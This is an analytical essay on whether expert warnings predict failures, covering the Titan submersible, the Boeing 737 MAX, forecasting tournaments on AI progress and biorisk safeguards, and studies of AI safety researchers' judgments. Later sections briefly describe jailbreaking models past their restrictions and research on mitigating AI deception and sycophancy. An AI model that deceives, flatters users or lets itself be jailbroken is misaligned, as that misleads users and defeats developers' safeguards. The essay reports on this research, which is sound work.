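| April 2019 | A submersible owner who had joined a test dive | Loud noises suggested a defect in one area of the hull | Planned more dives |
| Spring 2019 | The director of engineering | The hull was flexing too much to take to the Titanic | Ran more test dives, and later fired him |
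| July 2022 | A contractor | Passengers had heard a loud bang | Sent her home early |

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had seen "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separated layers and small holes) in pieces cut from the ends of the hull, according to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). After OceanGate dismissed him, he criticized the company's main safety measure, a set of sensors that listened for cracking and measured how the hull deformed. CBS News' *Titan submersible maker OceanGate faced safety lawsuit in 2018* quotes his claim in court that the system would give a warning "often milliseconds before an implosion".

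Another specialist disagreed with Lochridge. In June 2018 an engineer at a firm that advises on acoustic monitoring wrote to OceanGate that the sensors should detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe. The engineer presumably knew far more about acoustic sensors than Lochridge did.

Lochridge's pessimism proved more accurate. The hull had almost certainly started to come apart after the July 2022 dive with the loud bang, but on later dives the sensors never produced a signal that would have triggered an alert. The NTSB explains that OceanGate had based its expectations on earlier hulls made by a different method, and had never tested a hull of the new kind to failure. The sensors did record the damage. When investigators plotted the hull's deformation against depth, they saw a change after the July dive, 11 months before the implosion. OceanGate had plotted the same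 data against time and missed it. An engineer from the University of Washington told the Coast Guard that such a system could help people judge a hull's condition between dives, but was not designed to predict a catastrophic failure during one.

The most precise prediction came from Karl Stanley, who owned a submersible and had been on a test dive in April 2019. Three days later he wrote to Rush that the noises didn't match the usual ways such a hull fails and suggested a flaw in one place that was getting worse under pressure. Six weeks after the dive, a pilot found a crack about four feet long. In *Extracted emails Mr. Stanley Mr Rush re OceanGate Operations*, Stanley claimed to have more relevant experience than anyone else Rush could have thought of. He may have been right, and his diagnosis is as close as this case comes to a clean test of foresight. He based it on hearing the hull under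 load rather than on the drawings, much as Klein's fire officers read a burning building.

The letter from the specialists was less specific. It was written in the name of an industry group, the Marine Technology Society (2018), which never formally sent it, though a draft reached Rush. The signatories feared outcomes "from minor to catastrophic" and named no part that would fail, so the letter is weak evidence of foresight. They objected that OceanGate had no apparent intention of following the rules of DNV-GL, a certification body, and asked for a programme of prototype tests with outside witnesses. This was excellent advice, because the signatories didn't need to know how a carbon-fibre hull would fail to see that it should be tested first.

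### What OceanGate thought of experience

Rush's thinking about veterans resembles the view that experience misleads when a technology is new. In a 2020 interview he said that other operators typically employed former military submariners, "a whole bunch of 50-year-old White guys", and that he wanted a younger, more inspirational team. Fox Business' *OceanGate CEO explains why he didn't want to hire '50-year-old White guys'* also reports his remark that anybody could drive the submersible. According to Business Insider, he wanted intelligent, motivated younger people because OceanGate was "doing things that are completely new".

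Rush did hire some experienced people. He said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but told him in a recorded meeting that Lochridge's experience had led him to a view "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". The company fired Lochridge four days later. OceanGate's board included a retired Coast Guard admiral, but he told investigators that he had no background in marine safety. The US Coast Guard concluded that the board served mainly to make the company look credible.

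Rush's theory failed because the hull, though new, broke in a known way. Delamination is a known cause of buckling in layered materials, according to the NTSB, and the investigators found wrinkles, voids and separated layers in the hull. Two smaller models had already imploded or nearly done so at less than 3,000 metres, and the Titanic lies at more than 3,800. OceanGate then changed how it made the hull but didn't build another model to test the change, and recognising that as a bad sign didn't take 30 years of experience with submersibles.

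Several details complicate the case. Lochridge inspected a different hull from the one that imploded, because OceanGate scrapped the first after it cracked and built a second. Many of the 26 components on his list had nothing to do with the disaster. In his inspection report for OceanGate (2018), for example, he complained that the engineering director had refused to show him the pressure-test records for the viewport, but investigators traced the loss to the hull. The engineering director had designed the first hull and met Lochridge's earlier concerns with hostility, but he changed his mind when he saw the test data and refused to approve the hull in 2019. Paul-Henri Nargeolet, one of the dead, had chosen to board even though he had dived to the Titanic more than 30 times and had about as much relevant experience as anyone.

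The warnings also looked wrong for a long time. The second hull reached the Titanic 13 times, and someone scoring the critics' predictions in the summer of 2022 might have counted every one about that hull as a false alarm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Experienced reviewers examined and approved the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

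The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

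Boeing's engineers and test pilots had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, an emergency in which the tail moves when it shouldn't, and respond in the usual way within a few seconds. That seemed reasonable because every 737 pilot trains for it. But US accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement without simulating the failed sensor behind it. A false sensor reading also sets off other warnings, including a violently shaking control column and airspeed displays that disagree. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, while MCAS kept starting again after they corrected it.

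This looks like the mistake Dane describes, in which experts fit a new problem into an old pattern. The reviewers knew the individual failures well, and their familiarity with the runaway stabiliser may have made it harder for them to imagine a version that pilots would not recognise. Boeing also expanded MCAS during development, extending it to lower speeds and letting it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

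Some people at Boeing had seen signs of the danger. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing employee had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing wanted to avoid anything that would force airlines to retrain their pilots in simulators, so commercial pressure probably contributed, along with failures of foresight.

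After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA had already foreseen the danger by then, and its difficulty was deciding what to do about it.

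### Failures that a simple test would have caught

People without long experience can predict many failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Ding Yuan and colleagues studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used programs that store and process data across many computers. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost the service or their data.

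In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software first detected a minor error, but its error-handling code dealt with it badly. In 35%, the mistake in that code was trivial, such as a programmer leaving it empty or writing only a note to finish it later. Another 23% involved mistakes that would have been found by running every line of the error-handling code once. Simple checks could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures, or 28 of the 48.

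A reviewer could prevent such failures without foreseeing any of them, by insisting that programmers test what the software does when something goes wrong. Experience may have taught somebody that rule, but a beginner can apply it. Yuan's team even wrote a program that checks for three of the common mistakes. They ran it on nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it found.

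Yuan and colleagues didn't record how experienced the programmers were, so their study can't show whether veterans write better error-handling code or are more likely to notice when it is missing. It is also easier to say which test would have exposed a bug once the bug is known. The programs they studied were ordinary enough that the same mistakes kept recurring, and a new kind of system might fail in ways that don't fit the three rules. Even so, the result suggests that an organisation should make sure someone has done the dull checks before its most experienced people spend time on exotic failures. OceanGate, for example, didn't test a model of its new hull.

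### Judging warnings after the fact

Readers of these accident accounts know how they end, which makes the warnings look more convincing than they were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called *hindsight bias*, in 1975. He gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to judge the likelihood of four possible outcomes. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. People told that the British had won said the description made that outcome 57% likely. Those told of a different outcome thought that one had been more likely. In a further experiment, participants tried to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and largely failed.

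Investigators face the same problem when they decide that an accident was preventable or that a manager should have listened. It also affects memory, since an engineer who felt uneasy about ten projects may remember only the one that failed. Documents from before an accident are better evidence because nobody can revise them. Boisjoly's memo, Lochridge's inspection report and Stanley's email were all written before the accidents. Boisjoly's description of the managers' meeting and much of the testimony about OceanGate came afterward, although some of these later accounts may well be accurate.

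Like the bridge record, accident reports leave out most successes. In 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve the first hull for dives to the Titanic, Rush agreed to more test dives, and a pilot found the crack before one of them. The refusal may have saved lives, but the public knows about it only because another hull imploded four years later and investigators went through the company's history. Had OceanGate given up after the crack, there would have been no inquiry and almost no record of the warning that worked.

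Projects that succeed despite a warning are even less visible. Engineers have presumably objected to many launches, bridges and aircraft that turned out fine, but no one holds hearings to identify which warnings were unfounded.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose 5% of 1,000 projects fail, and experienced people give serious warnings before 80% of the failures but also before 40% of the successes. They would have warned about 40 projects that failed and 380 that succeeded.

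| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that fail | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Projects that succeed | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |
| Share that fail | 9.5% | 1.7% | 5% |

An investigator who studied the 50 failures would find warnings in 40 of them and might conclude that managers should obviously have listened. But only 40 of the 420 projects with warnings fail, so a warning should raise a manager's estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to about 9.5%.

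If warnings came before only 10% of successes, the same warning would raise the chance of failure to about 30%. In both cases, 40 of the 50 accident reports would contain a warning. A manager therefore couldn't learn from any number of such reports whether a veteran's warning means a 9.5% or a 30% chance of failure. Somebody would also have to count the warnings in successful projects.

With the figures in the table, two independent warnings would raise the chance of failure to about 17%. The specialists who signed the letter to OceanGate had talked about the company at the same conference, so their signatures counted as far fewer than 20 independent warnings. The warnings from Lochridge and Stanley were closer to independent, because Lochridge had inspected pieces of the hull and Stanley had heard it cracking a year later.

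A 9.5% chance of failure can still justify a precaution. If the precaution would remove the danger, it is worth taking whenever the loss it involves is less than 9.5% of the harm the failure would do. Waiting for a warmer day to launch Challenger would have been a tiny loss compared with a shuttle and seven lives. Abandoning a whole project because one experienced person is worried would often give up too much, but the critics of Titan mostly asked for tests, which would also have shown whether they were right.

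## Specialists against generalists in forecasting AI and its safeguards

Forecasting tournaments can show how often experienced people warn of failures that never come, which accident reports can't. Everyone answers the same questions in advance, usually with probabilities, and the organisers later score all the answers. Several tournaments have compared specialists in a subject with generalists who have a good forecasting record, and the most recent ones cover AI and the safeguards meant to contain it.

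### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who analysed politics and economics for a living to forecast world events. Over about two decades, 284 of them gave him tens of thousands of probabilities. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a government would spend more, less or about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that specialists forecast little better than well-informed people who specialised in something else. Both groups easily beat undergraduates but did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

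Tetlock also looked at whether years of experience affected accuracy, which few later researchers have done. Experience made virtually no difference, and neither did a doctorate or access to classified information. Style of thinking mattered more. People who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than people who explained everything with one big theory.

A record of past forecasts might identify good forecasters even if credentials don't. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in forecasting world events. Tetlock helped lead one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, scored their forecasts for a year and called the best 2% superforecasters. Most of them stayed well ahead in later years, so luck can't explain much of their success.

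The often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% rests on a comparison of methods for combining forecasts as well as of people. The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts with a carefully tuned formula, while the analysts traded on an internal prediction market, which probably had too few traders to work well. The questions also ranged so widely that a typical analyst must often have been forecasting outside their own subject.

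### The choice of questions

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that Tetlock had chosen questions that were hard even for experts. He argued that on easier questions, specialists would have beaten everyone else by a wide margin, as they did the undergraduates. This is a fair point about specialists in general, but it matters less for new technology, where reviewers mostly argue about the hard questions.

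A more serious difficulty is that tournament questions only cover events that someone has already thought of. An owner who hasn't thought about the hydrogen ferry's sensor won't ask whether it will fail in its first year. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Erika Mouynes (2026), a former foreign minister of Panama, graded 135 professional forecasts of the year ahead and found that only 16% named the event that went on to move markets. Surprises move markets most, so a low figure is to be expected. But someone could estimate the probabilities of known risks very well and still leave out the important one.

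### Canadian intelligence analysts

Professionals do better in a study of forecasts they made at work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The forecasts were very good on the whole, and their main fault was too little confidence. This is surprising because James Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly.

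Senior analysts were also better than junior ones at *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. This is some of the best evidence that forecasting improves over a career. However, it compares analysts by seniority, and intelligence services may promote those who forecast well. Several people also usually work on an intelligence report, so a forecast may not be one person's work.

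The analysts were forecasting things they already followed for their readers, an advantage Tetlock's experts lacked. Perhaps specialists who look mediocre on a researcher's questions would look competent on questions that come from their work. If so, an organisation should ask its veterans about the parts of a new system they work on, and be more careful with their views on everything else.

### The existential risk tournament

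Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in those subjects. The organisers belonged to the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

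Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse. But the typical specialist or superforecaster was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

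The forecasts about AI were different. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT was released, and everyone underestimated the progress that followed. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
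| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results all reflect the same general surprise at how fast AI was improving, so they aren't independent. If they were, they would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. On any single question the ratio is between two and four, and the weight of the evidence is probably closer to that than to 65.

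An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for people to forecast AI's scores on tests such as MATH. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, though specialists underestimated it too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters kept making the same mistake. The superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting geopolitics, where it is often sensible to expect little change. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, cautions that such skill doesn't necessarily carry over to other subjects.

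The tournament's results on climate technology suggest that specialists may have forecast AI better because they expect fast technological progress in general, rather than because they understood AI better. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

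In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may simply expect more of the technologies they work on. The AI specialists probably knew something useful, such as how quickly companies were building larger models, but four questions are too few to tell whether that knowledge or enthusiasm made their forecasts more accurate.

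The tournament also shows that a good short-term record reveals little about larger dangers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Scoring the 38 short-term questions didn't settle the disagreement, because accuracy on them had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback comes slowly and nobody has found good short-term proxies for the outcome.

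### Safeguards against biological misuse

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study more closely related to the failure of safeguards. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Both groups estimated how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates under different assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

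The specialists were well qualified. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of them have a doctorate and 59% report expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Their median estimates were:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
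| AI enables half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard combined measures by AI companies to stop *jailbreaking*, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, with a rule that the most capable models stay under their developers' control. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI had added. The superforecasters also expected a large reduction.

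Nobody knows whether they were right, and observing whether an epidemic occurs would be a poor test. The chance of ten years without one is 96% if the annual risk is 0.4%, and 88% if it is 1.25%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be only slightly more likely with excellent safeguards than with useless ones.

The panel also had to assume that governments and companies had put the safeguards in place, which is a different task from working out how a jailbreaking defence might fail. A virologist has no obvious advantage in finding such failures, and a security researcher who breaks these defences for a living might have given a very different estimate. So the agreement between specialists and superforecasters is only mildly reassuring.

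One of the survey's forecasts could be checked within months. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. By the specialists' own figures, this raised the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. They had expected this fivefold increase at least five years later than it came, so anyone using their dates to plan the safeguards would have started much too late.

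### What virologists expected of beginners

An AI that does well on a written test may still be unable to help a beginner in a laboratory. In 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether AI helps by giving 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic molecular biology tasks. Half had the internet, and the others also had several AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came in, to predict what share of each group would finish all three tasks.

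| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity specialists | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the superforecasters were closest and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest away. The differences between the groups' medians were not statistically significant. But Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone on 12 questions, and no virologist was among the best 15. If skill had nothing to do with profession, that would happen less than 2% of the time. (The cut-off of 15 was arbitrary, so the true evidence is weaker than this.)

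The virologists' main error was to overestimate how many beginners would succeed without AI. They forecast 30%, more than four times the actual share. Their median forecast was ten percentage points higher for beginners with AI, and the superforecasters' was eight points higher, so the two groups nearly agreed on how much AI would help. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how hard it was to learn. A veteran reviewing a safety measure could likewise overestimate how easily new staff will operate it.

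Forecasters in the two biological studies also erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to do well on the troubleshooting test years later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help novices. Evidently, someone can correctly predict how fast a system will improve and still be wrong about its effect on the people who use it.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared a range of AI forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. According to Todd, it would have worked quite well to assume that whatever these leaders predicted for the next six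 months would take six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low, although he had expected faster progress than most. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

His ranking is informal, because he chose which forecasts to include and had argued publicly that AI would advance quickly. Another set of forecasts looks more accurate. For the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The clearest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Cybench tests hacking skill, which people who design safeguards need to predict well.

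Specialists also made very large errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median prediction was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. These researchers were AI specialists, but most presumably didn't work on the newest models at the leading companies.

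Company leaders did see those models, often months before anyone else. They also control the budgets, so they can help make their predictions come true. But they have reasons to predict rapid progress whatever they believe, since such predictions attract investors and staff. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look like a good forecaster whenever progress is rapid, much as the climate specialists would have if hydrogen had become cheap.

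Their record on the speed of progress is a poor reason to trust them about safety, because their interests happened to bias them towards the right answer. The same interests bias them towards judging a product safe enough to sell, as they did OceanGate's chief executive.

### The expert panel

Todd belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which may eventually give better evidence than any single tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel every month, so it can follow how the same people change their minds. The panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

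By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than experts did. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's long-run impact about twice as much as experts had. These results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), suggest that good generalists can catch up with specialists once they get feedback.

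Both groups still underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the longest such task to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR credited an Anthropic model with three hours and six minutes.

In the next round, in May and June, the panel considered AI disasters that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate misuse of AI as a weapon (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

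This is a list of failure modes, but a very broad one. The operator of a power grid couldn't work out what to check from "errors in critical infrastructure". The list would be more useful if the panel specified which error it has in mind and which safeguard should have caught it.

The same round shows how much a question's wording can matter. The median forecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released, so a panellist who had foreseen it would have earned no credit.

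### Forecasting progress and forecasting failure

Closeness to the field seems to have helped people predict the speed of AI progress, at least until the superforecasters caught up. That is useful to anyone designing a safeguard, who needs to know what models it will face. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more than three years too slow. A safeguard designed around a similar timetable could face a model its designers hadn't expected until the end of the decade.

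But a test score is much easier to forecast than a failure, because it has a history, a trend and a clear definition. A formula that extends the trend often does as well as a person, but a safeguard that doesn't exist yet has no trend to extend. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters who misjudged the speed of AI progress were right that it would have no large effect on employment or the wider economy by now. A forecaster who misjudges capability therefore won't necessarily misjudge its consequences.

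Ordinary forecasting skill is also becoming easier to obtain. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. It is not yet known whether they can handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. Most questions about safeguards are conditional, because an organisation wants to know how much safer it would be if it added one.

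None of the comparisons about AI shows whether long experience helps, because the Forecasting Research Institute and Todd report accuracy for whole groups, such as experts and superforecasters, and not by years in the field. Tetlock did compare experts by years of experience and found virtually no benefit from extra years, but his experts were forecasting politics. The panel's organisers could repeat his test on AI fairly easily, since they already have the forecasts and would only need each member's years of experience.

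## What experienced AI safety researchers can predict about their own field

Forecasting tournaments are mostly about how fast AI will improve. People who work on AI safety have to make narrower judgments, such as whether a training method will stop a model from lying, or whether a planned experiment is worth three months' work. Since 2025, several teams have tested how well researchers make these judgments. Because the field is young, its "experienced" researchers often have only a few years in it, and these tests concern competent specialists more than veterans.

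### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 proposals for safety research. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, three in answer to each of 45 questions. One question concerned defences that score well in tests but fail against new attacks.

Four researchers read each set of three proposals. Working alone, they scored each proposal from one to five and rated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Random choices would match half the time.

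| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement in general, perhaps because partners moved towards each other but not towards the other pair. Only the strongly confident preferences after discussion clearly beat chance, matching 68% of the time. They made up just 65 of 353 preferences, so the true figure could easily lie anywhere from 57% to 79%. The medium-confidence preferences matched less often than chance, which is probably noise and a reason not to read too much into the 68%.

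To build a test for AI models, Baig's team kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these choices. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. So researchers usually agree when one proposal looks clearly better to a confident colleague, but a manager choosing between two plausible proposals will seldom see such a clear difference.

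The team also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
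| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Longer experience could plausibly help resolve disagreements about earlier work and about what to expect from techniques, which together make up about a third of the total. Clearer writing and a second reading would resolve nearly a quarter. More experience would not settle disagreements about how much novelty should count.

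The researchers sometimes scored proposals outside their own specialities. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match proposals to each researcher's narrower area of expertise, which might raise agreement.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Two people can agree and both be wrong, as the A/B testers who kept choosing the same losing web pages were. But frequent disagreement does limit how accurate people can be. Suppose each pair of proposals has a right answer. Whenever two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a share *a* of the pairs, their average accuracy can therefore be at most

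*a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*)/2

With 53% agreement, the limit is 76.5%, and the researchers would reach it only if they were right every time they agreed.

Their real accuracy is probably lower. If both researchers are right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53% then implies each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. If they share misconceptions, their accuracy could be lower.

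A field can have an excellent reviewer even when average agreement between reviewers is near chance. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with a colleague who is right 54% of the time on only 53% of pairs. But near-chance agreement does mean that an organisation can't assume any particular researcher judges proposals well.

These calculations assume a right answer exists, but there may not be one when two people disagree about the value of novelty. The scores also recorded preferences, and nobody carried out the research to test them.

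### Picking the method that works

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used questions with known answers. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. A pair might be two ways to jailbreak a model, where the better one succeeds more often. Choosing between them is fairly close to predicting which attack will get past a safeguard.

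Wen's team recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. They had written between two and 90 papers each, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. Each group judged between six and 12 pairs of ideas, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority chose the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). An AI system the team had trained on earlier results chose it in 29 (64.4%).

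Wen and colleagues also picked out the best researcher in each topic after seeing the scores. Together, these five people were right 60.0% of the time. Choosing winners afterwards rewards luck. If all 25 researchers had tossed coins to judge nine pairs each, the best of the five in each topic would have scored about 69% on average. The researchers' answers weren't fully independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but the 60% is not evidence that any of them had real skill.

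The study is too small to show that the researchers had no ability to predict which idea was better. With 45 pairs, a majority vote that is right 60% of the time in the long run could still score 48.9%. The team had also chosen challenging pairs. The researchers seem to have made some of their errors by favoring mathematical complexity, often choosing the more complex idea when it was the worse one.

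Wen and colleagues write that even experts need substantial experience to acquire this skill. That may be true, but their study compared people to AI, not more experienced researchers to less experienced ones.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that experts' scores for research ideas were a poor guide to how the finished projects scored. They started with 43 ideas about language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI model, which experts had scored without seeing any results. Another 43 researchers then spent about 100 hours each carrying them out, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who had come up with the ideas. The table gives average scores out of ten.

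| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The experts expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones, but the AI's ideas lost nearly two points for effectiveness once somebody tried them. Scores for the human ideas hardly changed on average, except for overall quality. This doesn't show that the experts could tell which human ideas would succeed, because Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after it was tried were only weakly correlated in most cases. They found a moderately negative correlation for excitement about the AI's ideas.

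Different reviewers did the scoring before and after, so ordinary differences between them explain some of the weak correlation. Only six of the 43 projects were about safety, but the overrating of AI-written ideas still matters for safety work, where AI models now write many of the plans that people review. The overrating may also help explain why the researchers in Baig's study disagreed so much, since an AI model wrote every proposal they read.

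### Proposing fixes for known failures

Someone who invents a safety measure is also predicting that it will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected 30 ideas for safety measures from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures in the study, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). They had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

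Chen's team tested the ideas on small AI models. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and for three of those seven, no idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, since a method had to improve results on every one of three to five tests to score at all, but the ideas came from specialists who had published on the problems they were trying to fix.

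AI agents worked on the same seven failures, and for each one the best method they found beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

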